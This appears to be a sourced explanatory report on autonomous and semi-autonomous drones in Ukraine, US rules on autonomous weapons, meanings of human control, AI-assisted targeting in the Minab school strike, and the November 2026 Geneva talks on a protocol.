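The Hornet is a fixed-wing drone with a wingspan of about 2.2 metres, which Ukrainian crews use against trucks and other vehicles far behind the front. According to *American Hornet* (Shumlianskyi, 2026), it carries up to 4.5 kilograms of explosive, and one German analyst estimates that it costs less than €5,000. Its cameras usually allow it to lock on from 300 to 500 metres away, a distance it covers in five to nine seconds when diving at 200 kilometres an hour. It has missed when the automatic dive failed to allow for small obstacles in the way.

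A defence source told Janes that Ukraine used more than 10,000 Hornet drones in the three months before September 2026, and that most of their strikes relied on AI guidance and targeting (Rozouvan, 2026, *Ukraine uses more than 10,000 Hornet loitering munitions in Russia strikes*). That is about 110 a day, but under 2 per cent of the drones Ukraine would use in three months at its 2025 rate of 200,000 a month. The figure comes from a single source and counts drones sent out, not vehicles hit.

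### Swarms and the Russian V2U

Terminal guidance doesn't reduce the number of people a unit needs. CSIS's *Defining Autonomy*, published in mid-2026, counts three to six people involved each time an FPV drone hits a target. Units would need fewer people if one person could direct many drones at once.

A swarm, in the strict sense, is a group of drones that exchange information and divide the work among themselves. If one drone attacks the first truck in a column, the others need that information so they can attack different trucks. If two drones are shot down, the rest have to take over their share of the work. Fifty drones launched together, each with its own pilot, are not a swarm. In early 2025 Ukraine had run only small experiments with swarms. Their radio links are a weakness, because jamming can cut drones off from each other as well as from their pilots.

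In May 2025 a Ukrainian specialist in radio warfare observed six Russian drones flying together, with wings of different colours that let them recognise each other. The Institute for the Study of War reports that Russia was launching 30 to 50 drones of this type a day, in test groups of two to six. They carried 3-kilogram warheads up to 80 kilometres and navigated by comparing the terrain with stored images. They also reportedly detected, classified and selected their own targets, and could strike without an operator's approval.

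The description fits the V2U, which CSIS calls the closest anyone has come to full autonomy. If the reports are right, the drone chooses whom to kill, and Russia was launching perhaps 900 to 1,500 of them a month. That would matter far more than any single test.

But analysts disagree about what these drones do. Their parts reportedly include a good camera, a laser rangefinder and a powerful video processor. This hardware could support such decisions, but it doesn't show how well the software makes them or whether a person picked the target before launch. In early 2026 Kateryna Stepanenko, a Russia researcher at the Institute for the Study of War, told Euromaidan Press that automatic decision-making was "still missing" on both sides. *Defining Autonomy* contradicts itself, saying first that nobody has fielded a drone that does everything alone and a few pages later that Russia is already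 fielding fully autonomous systems.

In most other Russian systems, a person chooses the target. The operator of the Tyuvik, for example, a light attack drone that went into serial production in May 2025, picks the target before the drone's software homes in on it.

### Which of them are autonomous weapons?

Governments have not agreed on an international definition of a lethal autonomous weapon, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Defense Primer*. The American definition, in the Department of Defense's *Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (Directive 3000.09, 2023), is precise enough to apply to real machines. It covers weapons that, once activated, can select and attack targets without further input from an operator. A weapon still counts as autonomous if a person can stop the attack, because the attack goes ahead if that person does nothing.

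A semi-autonomous weapon is one that its makers intend to attack only targets an operator has selected. The operator may select one tank or one particular formation of tanks. Selecting a type, such as any tank of a certain model, is not enough. The test therefore turns on who chooses, however much of the flying and searching the software does. (In June 2026 a presidential memorandum ordered the department to update the directive within 90 days. The wording here is from the 2023 version.)

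| Weapon | Who chooses the target | Class under the directive | Evidence for who chooses |
|---|---|---|---|
| Landmine | Nobody; the victim sets it off | Outside the directive | Certain |
| Shahed sent to fixed coordinates | The crew, before launch | Semi-autonomous | Strong, from many wrecks |
| Fibre-optic FPV drone | The pilot's side | Outside the directive | Strong, from daily use by both armies |
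| FPV drone with terminal guidance | The pilot's side | Semi-autonomous | Strong, from demonstrations and users |
| Bumblebee | The operator, from the software's suggestions | Semi-autonomous | One unnamed source close to the maker |
| Hornet | Probably the operator | Probably semi-autonomous | Published accounts conflict |
| Ten quadcopters near Bakhmut, 2024 | Reportedly the software | Autonomous, if the report is true | One named developer |
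| V2U | Reportedly the software | Autonomous, if the reports are true | Analysts disagree |

The directive excludes landmines, whether or not they fit the definition. A landmine kills without an operator, so it seems to fit, but arguably a pressure plate doesn't select anything. The directive also excludes munitions that an operator guides by hand, such as wire-guided ones, and a fibre-optic FPV drone is a modern version of those.

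A Shahed flying to fixed coordinates spends hours without human contact, but it does not choose its target. The D4 in the rain is harder to classify because it had to search for its car and recognise it. It is still semi-autonomous, since a person had picked out that particular car.

The directive classes terminal guidance towards a selected target as a semi-autonomous function, even when the software fails. If a tracker jumps from a tank to a tractor, the drone attacks something that nobody chose, but the directive treats that as a malfunction because the designers meant the drone to hit the tank.

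A source told Janes that the Bumblebee's software identifies possible targets and the operator picks one, and that the company deliberately built the drone "to not be fully autonomous". The company has an obvious interest in that account, and outsiders can't inspect the code. Even if the account is accurate, the software has some influence over the choice, because an operator in a hurry is unlikely to attack something it hasn't marked.

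Sources conflict on how much the Hornet decides for itself. Janes' reference book credits it with "autonomous detection, tracking, and engagement of targets", which suggests an autonomous weapon. Shumlianskyi, drawing on Russian studies of wreckage and on media reports, writes that the operator sees prompts on the screen and decides which target to attack. StrategyPage's *Electronic Weapons* (2026) also describes the operator confirming targets. The maker's stated policy on the Bumblebee also suggests human control. The Janes book may be listing what the software can do at each stage, without specifying who makes the decisions between stages.

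It isn't entirely clear how much the Hornet decides for itself. Hornets have sometimes switched from a vehicle to infantry in mid-attack, and observers can't tell whether an operator or the software made the change. The drone can also fly its route without a constant radio link. If it has a setting that lets it attack without confirmation, it would count as autonomous under the directive even if crews never used that setting, because the definition is based on what a weapon can do.

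### The test near Bakhmut

On 10 June 2026, New Scientist reported that fully autonomous drones had killed people in Ukraine two years earlier. The Oxford Internet Institute's *Fully autonomous drones have killed human soldiers for the first time* (2026) says a senior figure in the Ukrainian defence industry had described a test of drones set to destroy anything in a given area. That figure was Alexander Kokhanovskyy, a drone developer. Small Wars Journal's *Line Crossed?* (2026) describes a one-off mission in which ten quadcopters flew towards the front near Bakhmut, set to destroy whatever they encountered. A later article in the same journal, *Fully Autonomous Drones Reportedly Kill in Ukraine* (2026), places the mission near Chasiv Yar, just west of Bakhmut, and says the drones had a setting called "Terminator mode".

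The drones sent back no video. In *Ukrainian Autonomous Drone Killed Russian Soldiers*, Niles quotes Kokhanovskyy as saying of that mode, "Everything it sees will be killed." The company later sent piloted drones to look, and they found two dead soldiers and a destroyed truck.

If Kokhanovskyy's account is accurate, the quadcopters were autonomous weapons under the directive, because the software chose which soldiers to attack within an area that people had chosen. The software may have been simple. Where its operators expect only enemies, a drone can attack anything resembling a person or a vehicle, much as a mine explodes regardless of who sets it off.

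The evidence is thin, though, because it rests on the account of one man, whose industry benefits from looking advanced. Ukrainian military officials didn't answer New Scientist's questions, and the government has not confirmed the test. Officially, Ukraine uses no such weapons. The bodies and the truck are consistent with his account, but Chasiv Yar was under constant fire in 2024, and a piloted drone or a shell could have left the same scene. Without video, nobody can show which drone hit what. Even on Kokhanovskyy's account, the ten drones left a total of three known victims and wrecks, so several probably hit nothing that anyone found.

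The story is believable mainly because the technology is feasible. Azhnyuk told the Kyiv Independent that one-off demonstrations of full autonomy were already possible, and that mass deployment was the hard part. In 2024, a developer willing to accept false alarms could have connected a recognition program to terminal guidance and left out the pilot's confirmation.

### When the choosing happens somewhere else

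In all these cases the weapon is assumed to be the drone itself, but the software that picks the target may run elsewhere. CSIS argues that the definition of an autonomous weapon should also cover programs that gather reports from many sensors and assign targets to groups of drones. Ukraine's Delta system already gathers many of these reports, but people still decide what to attack.

If a later version also assigned the targets, each drone would fly to a particular truck that no person had chosen. The directive arguably covers this already, since it defines an operator as a person and requires an operator to select the target. But an official who reviewed only the drone would find nothing wrong, because the drone itself would look semi-autonomous.

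## What human control means and who wants to require it

Governments that agree on almost nothing else about autonomous weapons say they want people to keep control of them. They can easily agree on this because "human control" covers at least three arrangements, in which people decide different things at different times.

### Three kinds of control

The Cipher Brief's *Human vs. Machine*, an essay on Ukraine's experience, sets out the usual terms. With a human in the loop, a weapon attacks only after a person has authorised it. With a human on the loop, it attacks on its own while a person supervises and can override it. With the human out of the loop, nobody authorises or supervises the attack.

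Even when a drone chooses its own target, somebody has decided where to send it, how long it may search and what it may attack. One commander might let a drone attack only tanks, for ten minutes, over a field that a reconnaissance crew has just checked for civilians. Another might let it attack any vehicle in a district until its battery runs out. Humans are out of the loop in both cases, but the first commander has a far better idea of what the drone will hit.

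| Kind of control | What the person decides | If the person does nothing | Example |
|---|---|---|---|
| Approving each strike | Whether to attack this target | No attack | FPV drone with terminal guidance |
| Supervising | Whether to stop an attack | The attack goes ahead | Interceptor that attacks drones under supervision |
| Setting limits in advance | Area, time and type of target | The attack goes ahead, and nobody can stop it | The quadcopters reportedly tested near Bakhmut in 2024 |

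A weapon's category can change in mid-flight if jamming cuts its link to the operator. When a supervised drone loses contact, only the limits set in advance still apply, unless its designers made it break off the attack. A pilot who has locked a drone on to a truck also can't call off the attack if the link then fails, even if the reason for approving it no longer holds.

### What makes approval real

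A person who presses a button for every strike may still have little control. To make a real decision, that person needs enough time, information that could reveal a mistake, and the freedom to refuse.

Ukraine's Avengers software can identify up to 12,000 enemy targets a week in video from drones and cameras, according to an essay in The Cipher Brief. That is about one every 50 seconds. The essay warns that exhausted analysts may "rubber-stamp" what they can't properly check. But if each check takes five minutes, 12,000 checks take 1,000 hours, or a week's work for 25 people. Proper checking therefore depends on staffing as well as on the software's speed.

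To catch a mistake, a reviewer may need to know how old the picture is or what the building next door is used for. More time doesn't help a reviewer who sees only the picture and label that the software produced.

Freedom to refuse a strike depends partly on incentives. Ukraine's e-points reward units for targets they destroy, so a crew that calls off a doubtful strike earns no points for it. Officers under pressure to keep up a fast campaign may also find it easier to approve a target than to explain a delay.

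The Cipher Brief suggests treating approval rates near 100 per cent as a warning sign when the workload is heavy. But the rate alone is hard to interpret. If the software is right 95 times in 100, a perfect reviewer approves 95 targets and a careless one approves all 100, so their rates look similar. A better check would be to slip known false targets into the queue and count how many the reviewers reject, much as airports test luggage screeners.

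### The case for letting software choose

In May, Kramer's *Enter the killer robots* quoted Mykhailo Fedorov, then Ukraine's defence minister, as saying the world needs security and "only autonomous weapons can ensure it". Fedorov called them "the new nuclear weapons" and predicted that robots would eventually do all the fighting, in a kill zone with no people in it. Kyrylo Budanov, the head of Ukraine's Presidential Office, argued in April that both armies had got about as much as they could from existing ways of controlling drones. "The next stage is full integration of artificial intelligence," he wrote, according to Euromaidan Press' *A surprise for the enemy* (2026). Budanov wants systems that identify targets on their own and said Ukraine was already developing them.

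The argument for delegating the choice of target to software goes roughly like this:

1. Jamming cuts radio links, so a pilot can't always approve an attack.
2. Pilots are scarce, and the enemy hunts them.
3. Software reacts faster than people do.
4. An army that lets software choose therefore loses fewer of its own soldiers.

Some supporters go further and say that a government that can take its soldiers out of danger this way has a duty to do so.

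Jamming is a serious problem, but pilots can get around it with fibre-optic cable or terminal guidance and still choose the target themselves. Together these methods cover much of the fighting near the front. Planners can choose fixed targets further away, such as refineries, weeks ahead, so software doesn't need to choose those either. The argument that jamming makes autonomy necessary therefore applies only to moving targets beyond the reach of a cable, in places where the pilot loses the picture before finding anything to attack. These cases matter to an army that wants to destroy supply trucks far behind the front, and they could become more common if fibre runs short or jammers improve.

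Drone operators are also in danger. One Ukrainian brigade reported losing up to 70 per cent of its operators in a single week, according to The Cipher Brief. Fedorov said the country "needs to remove UAV operators from the battlefield", and the near-term plan was to let them fly drones from anywhere in Ukraine. That would protect operators and still leave every decision to them, as long as their links to the drones held. Neither remote piloting nor software that chooses targets would protect the soldiers who carry drones forward and launch them.

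The shortage of pilots is a better reason to automate flying than to automate the approval of attacks. Suppose a pilot spends 20 minutes on a mission, including 20 seconds deciding whether to attack. These figures are invented, but deciding is surely a small part of the work. Software that flew the drone, searched the area and then asked for permission would free more than 98 per cent of the pilot's time. Removing the request for permission would free less than 2 per cent more. The pilot still needs a working link when the request arrives, so this argument holds only if jamming doesn't cut the link.

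Speed matters most in air defence. The Cipher Brief describes a Ukrainian interceptor, the Octopus, as designed to destroy incoming drones without a person approving each interception. Waiting for approval during a mass attack could lead to deaths on the ground, and shooting down a Shahed kills no crew. The main risk is to crewed aircraft in the same airspace. Kuwait mistakenly shot down three American fighters, and an automated defence could make the same mistake faster.

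Attacks on people and vehicles rarely need that speed. An FPV drone is usually in the air for minutes, so waiting a few seconds for a person to approve the strike makes little difference, unless a soldier is about to take cover in a cellar.

Whether delegation saves an army's own soldiers depends partly on where they are. Current software can't tell the two armies' soldiers apart, so a commander would have to be sure that no Ukrainian soldiers were in the search area. This is easier to be sure of deep in Russian-held territory, but many Ukrainian civilians live there.

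Ukrainian commanders are divided about Fedorov's vision. Some told Kramer that a rapid move to uncrewed fighting was disconnected from the reality of muddy trenches. Kyrylo Veres, who commands the K-2 brigade, was glad to have a minister who was "on one wavelength with us". Veres was praising Fedorov's interest in technology, and his praise doesn't show that he wants drones that choose whom to kill.

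### The case against

The main objection is that machines can't reliably recognise people they must not attack. The laws of war protect civilians and soldiers who are surrendering or too badly wounded to fight. They also require attackers to take precautions and to weigh the expected harm to civilians against the military gain. A soldier lying still may be wounded, dead or hiding. Someone who raises both hands may be surrendering or shielding their face from the drone.

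This objection fits the software in use today, but better training data could weaken it. Ukraine has more than 5 million annotated battlefield videos, including footage of people running or hiding as drones close in. Developers could use such footage to teach a drone to recognise surrender, or to chase people more effectively. Fedorov told Kramer that "the risks are not as high as you think", and aides said the technology mostly identified equipment rather than soldiers. Neither statement included an error rate, which a commander would need to judge the risk.

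Letting software attack only equipment avoids some of the danger, but a tank's crew may be climbing out to surrender, and the pickup that takes ammunition forward may bring wounded soldiers back. The International Committee of the Red Cross has recommended a similar restriction since 2021. It wants governments to ban autonomous weapons that target people, as well as any whose effects the user can't predict, and to limit the rest by type of target, area and length of use. These rules would allow an Octopus interceptor to attack a Shahed drone but forbid a quadcopter set to attack any soldier it finds.

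The other objection, raised in *‘You cannot hold a machine accountable’* (Stanciuc, 2026), is about responsibility. Small Wars Journal asks whether the engineer, the manufacturer, the commander or the state should be held responsible when software picks the wrong target.

Commanders remain legally responsible for the weapons they use. An officer who sends a drone into an inhabited village, knowing that it attacks anything that moves, has made a decision that a court can judge. The case is harder when a careful officer uses a well-tested weapon within sensible limits and it still kills a farmer. There may be no crime to prosecute, just as there may be none when a faulty shell falls short, though the state may owe compensation.

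Missing evidence could be the bigger problem. Small Wars Journal points out that a drone flying without a link may leave no video or operator's log. A recorder aboard a one-way drone would usually be destroyed with it. Before launch, armies could at least record who set the area, the time and the permitted targets. An investigator could then judge that decision even without knowing exactly what the drone detected.

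Small Wars Journal also warns of a "flash crash", in which opposing automated forces react to each other before anyone can de-escalate. This seems less of a danger in Ukraine, where the armies are already fighting at full scale, than on a tense border where one mistaken attack could start a war.

### Kherson, where the pilots could see

Around the southern city of Kherson, Russian drone pilots have attacked people they could see clearly. They dropped explosives on people who were walking, cycling or driving, and hit ambulances. The UN's Independent International Commission of Inquiry on Ukraine examined attacks along more than 100 kilometres of the Dnipro's Ukrainian-held right bank. In May 2025 it concluded that Russian forces had committed murder as a crime against humanity and the war crime of attacking civilians. By then the attacks had killed almost 150 civilians, according to official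 Ukrainian counts. That October the commission extended its findings to a stretch of more than 300 kilometres across three regions. Russia denies that it targets civilians.

These pilots had live video and time to look at their targets. A rule requiring a person to approve every strike would not have prevented the attacks, because a person did approve them. The attacks were already illegal, but the pilots' army was unwilling to enforce the law.

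Autonomous drones work within limits that people set, so commanders who tolerate attacks on cyclists could set a drone to attack everything that moves along a road. Supporters of autonomy sometimes argue that software feels no hatred or wish for revenge, but that would not prevent such attacks. Commanders would also need fewer people to take part, whereas a campaign flown by hand requires many pilots, any of whom may refuse, talk or keep a recording. Human pilots carried out the attacks in Kherson, but videos that appeared on Russian Telegram channels became part of the evidence and made the attacks easier to investigate.

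### Minab, where people approved the target

On the morning of 28 February 2026, explosions brought down the Shajareh Tayyebeh primary school in Minab, in southern Iran. Teachers had been asking parents by phone to collect their children because bombs had begun to fall on Tehran. AP (2026) reconstructed the attack and found that at least one American missile had struck the school. The monitoring group Airwars has identified 157 of the dead, including 123 children, all 13 or younger. Iranian state media put the toll at 168.

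The school shared a walled compound with an Iranian Revolutionary Guard base and had once been part of the base. Satellite pictures show a single site in 2013 and a fence and separate entrance for the school in 2016, according to The New Arab's *US ignored intelligence warnings before deadly Minab school strike, report reveals* (2026).

American forces hit more than 1,000 targets that day with the help of the Maven Smart System, built by the software company Palantir. Maven combines satellite pictures, drone video and intelligence reports to suggest targets. It also helps choose the weapons to use against them, according to Klare's *AI Plays Major Role in the War on Iran* (2026). The Washington Institute's *AI Accelerated U.S. Operations in Iran* describes Claude, Anthropic's language model, as an extra layer of reasoning within Maven. According to The New York Times (2026), Claude works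 with Maven to pick out points of interest but does not directly create targets.

Maven supported almost all of the roughly 13,500 American strikes in Iran, according to *America's AI War Has No Civilian Stop Rule* (2026). Its role in the strike on the Minab school is still uncertain. The Asser Institute's *Three questions regarding the US' strike on the Minab school in Iran* notes that the attack did not necessarily involve Maven's Claude-powered tools. Admiral Cooper of US Central Command said in March that "humans will always make final decisions", as quoted in Newswav's *Old intelligence and AI?*.

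Most accounts blame old information. The Defense Intelligence Agency had labelled the school a target and passed that label to Central Command, according to Gizmodo. A US official told AP that an analyst had identified the building as a school as early as seven years before, but that the people who prepared the targets never learned of it. CNN's sources, cited by The New Arab, said the Pentagon's own targeting platform contained repeated warnings to recheck old intelligence, and that senior officers bypassed them for "expediency". A separate surveillance tool had detected the changes at the site, but its findings never reached the database.

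There is less agreement about AI's role in the school strike. Officials told the New York Times that AI was "unlikely" to be the cause, and *Humans — not AI — are to blame for deadly Iran school strike* (Albergotti, 2026) reports that former officers blame people. In *Deadly Iran school strike casts shadow over Pentagon's AI targeting push* (Livingstone, 2026), Ihor Matviyuk, who runs a Ukrainian company that makes semi-autonomous drones, says, "The main problem was not the AI." He had no inside knowledge but thought the strike almost certainly used coordinates someone had supplied. But *How Trump's Iran war was betrayed by AI* (O'Connor, 2026) lists over-reliance on AI among the causes that US officials have reportedly given, alongside outdated intelligence and ignored warnings.

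Nobody has published evidence that software mistook the school for a military building. The school's label was apparently wrong before any program used it. AI may still have contributed by enabling attacks on so many places so quickly. If a proper recheck took four hours (an invented figure), 1,000 targets would need 4,000 hours, or a week's work for 100 people. Larry Lewis, a former US government adviser on civilian harm, told O'Connor that AI that merely copies existing military tasks can speed up errors caused by unchallenged assumptions. Opinio Juris' *AI-Enabled Targeting and the Structural Strain on International Humanitarian Law* (2026) similarly argues that these systems amplify existing failures.

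Defenders facing a Shahed have only minutes to act, but the United States chose the day of this attack and had time to recheck the target. The base and the school had stood side by side for a decade. As far as anyone knows, people did approve the target, but they lacked a crucial fact about it, and others had set aside warnings that might have supplied that fact.

The Pentagon had also weakened its own safeguards. Defence Secretary Hegseth cut the staff of the Civilian Protection Center of Excellence, an office that Congress ordered in 2022. Wes Bryant, who worked there, told AP that the cuts stopped the office from updating the lists of schools, hospitals and other places that American forces must not strike. Those lists were already known to be out of date.

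A UN fact-finding mission reported in September that it had "reasonable grounds" to believe the United States had committed the war crime of launching indiscriminate attacks, at Minab and in a second strike the same day. "Reasonable grounds" is a lower standard of proof than a criminal conviction requires. The mission concluded that the school was the intended point of impact and was not hit by a missile meant for the base, according to AP's *UN-backed experts cite possible US war crimes in Iran strikes*. This is compatible with the reports of old data, since officers could have aimed at the building without knowing it was a school. President Trump had earlier told reporters, "I don't think it was us," and the White House dismissed the findings.

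The US military opened its inquiry into the Minab school strike in March and had still not released the results by 26 November, according to The Jerusalem Post's *Pentagon delayed intelligence review into Iran school strike*. After an American missile killed ten civilians in Kabul in 2021, the Pentagon accepted responsibility in less than a month. People, not software, made the final decisions in Iran, yet nine months later nobody has publicly answered for the Minab strike, which casts doubt on the claim that human approval guarantees accountability.

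Evidence from elsewhere gives little support to the hope that AI makes targeting safer for civilians. *Maven's dawn* (Shabibi, 2026), written for Airwars about early American use of military AI in Somalia, found that civilian harm rose after the AI was introduced. This doesn't prove that the software caused the rise, because the number of strikes and the rules for them can change at the same time.

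### What the United States and Ukraine allow

The US Defense Department's 2023 directive requires that commanders and operators can exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force", but it does not require a person to approve every shot. An officer can meet that standard by deciding where, when and against what to use a weapon that then picks its own targets. Small Wars Journal criticizes the directive for leaving "appropriate" partly undefined, especially for cases where jamming cuts the operator's link to the weapon.

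The rules are least strict for supervised weapons that defend bases and vehicles against sudden or massed attacks. Senior officials must review most other autonomous weapons before development and again before use. The Pentagon set up an Autonomous Warfare Command in October 2026, so it evidently expects to use more autonomous weapons.

A system like Maven is not an autonomous weapon as long as people approve the targets it suggests, so those reviews do not cover it. The laws of war still apply to every strike. Even a complete ban on autonomous weapons would not have covered the Minab attack. *America's AI War Has No Civilian Stop Rule* calls for a safeguard that the United States does not have, a requirement to pause and hold an independent audit after grave harm to civilians.

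Ukraine officially does not use weapons that select and attack targets without human involvement, and it has supported UN resolutions that stress the human role. Small Wars Journal adds that Ukraine prohibits AI in the final stage of interception. Taken literally, that would forbid the terminal guidance Ukrainian units use every day, so the ban presumably covers the decision to attack and not the steering. Even this narrower ban is hard to reconcile with The Cipher Brief's description of the Octopus, unless officials count supervision as human involvement or apply the policy only to attacks on people.

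Fedorov and Budanov both described a future that goes beyond this official position. Ukraine's policy looks more like a description of the current rules for its forces than a commitment about the future.

### The Geneva conference

Governments have discussed autonomous weapons for years under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons, a treaty with 128 member countries. Its protocols restrict particular weapons, such as blinding lasers. Members decide by consensus, which in practice gives each a veto.

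Countries met in Geneva in November 2026 for a review conference that campaigners had hoped would start negotiations on a binding protocol. The Red Cross, supported by the UN secretary-general and Pope Leo, asked for binding rules within a year. Stop Killer Robots, a coalition of campaign groups, wants "new international law to ensure human control over force" (website carrying its *RevCon Press release Sat 21st*). *Russia and the United States block legal rules on AI weapons* (Løvold, 2026) reports that a clear majority of countries backed a plan early in the week to negotiate a protocol by 2028.

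Russia blocked the agenda on the first day and kept out observers, including the European Union, so the talks went ahead informally. The United States proposed five more years of discussion about optional guidelines. According to Stanciuc, EU diplomats told Politico that Britain, South Korea, Japan, Turkey and Israel also resisted binding rules. France wanted a document with both binding and non-binding parts, and Germany wanted an "international instrument" instead of a binding protocol.

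Løvold followed the text as it shrank. By Thursday evening, square brackets, which mark disputed wording, surrounded every part of the proposal that would have created a commitment. On Friday afternoon, a new draft offered a "framework protocol", a term nobody seemed able to explain. At about 2 a.m. on Saturday, the draft was an agreement to "negotiate, by consensus, an instrument, including prohibitions and restrictions". By 3:30 a.m., it no longer contained "negotiate" or "prohibitions and restrictions". Russia had reportedly objected to both phrases, and its chief delegate was said to have no instructions from Moscow to accept any negotiations.

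The final decision was to "elaborate, by consensus, an instrument", which leaves open whether the instrument will be binding. A group of government experts will report back in 2028. A Brazilian diplomat told Politico that countries that wanted a treaty, such as Brazil, Austria and Ireland, gave way in the last hours because they feared leaving with nothing.

The two o'clock text would have committed the experts to include prohibitions and restrictions, and the final text does not. That omission matters more than the change of verb, because diplomats can negotiate while calling it elaborating, and the experts could still draft a binding protocol. Any country can block the result in 2028, as it could have under the stronger text.

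The Red Cross said it regretted the outcome. Nicole van Rooijen, who directs Stop Killer Robots, said delay "puts civilians and humanity at risk". Max Tegmark of the Future of Life Institute, which campaigns on the dangers of AI, called the result "an empty agreement". Russia and the United States got most of what they wanted, though their stated aims differed. The United States says it wants voluntary guidelines, while Russia would not accept even wording that mentioned negotiating rules.

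Løvold concludes that governments serious about a treaty will have to negotiate it outside the convention. Governments did this to ban landmines in 1997 and cluster bombs in 2008, and no single country could stop them. Russia and the United States have joined neither ban and would probably stay out of one on autonomous weapons too. A ban would still bind the countries that signed it, and might make their companies and banks wary of supplying those that did not.
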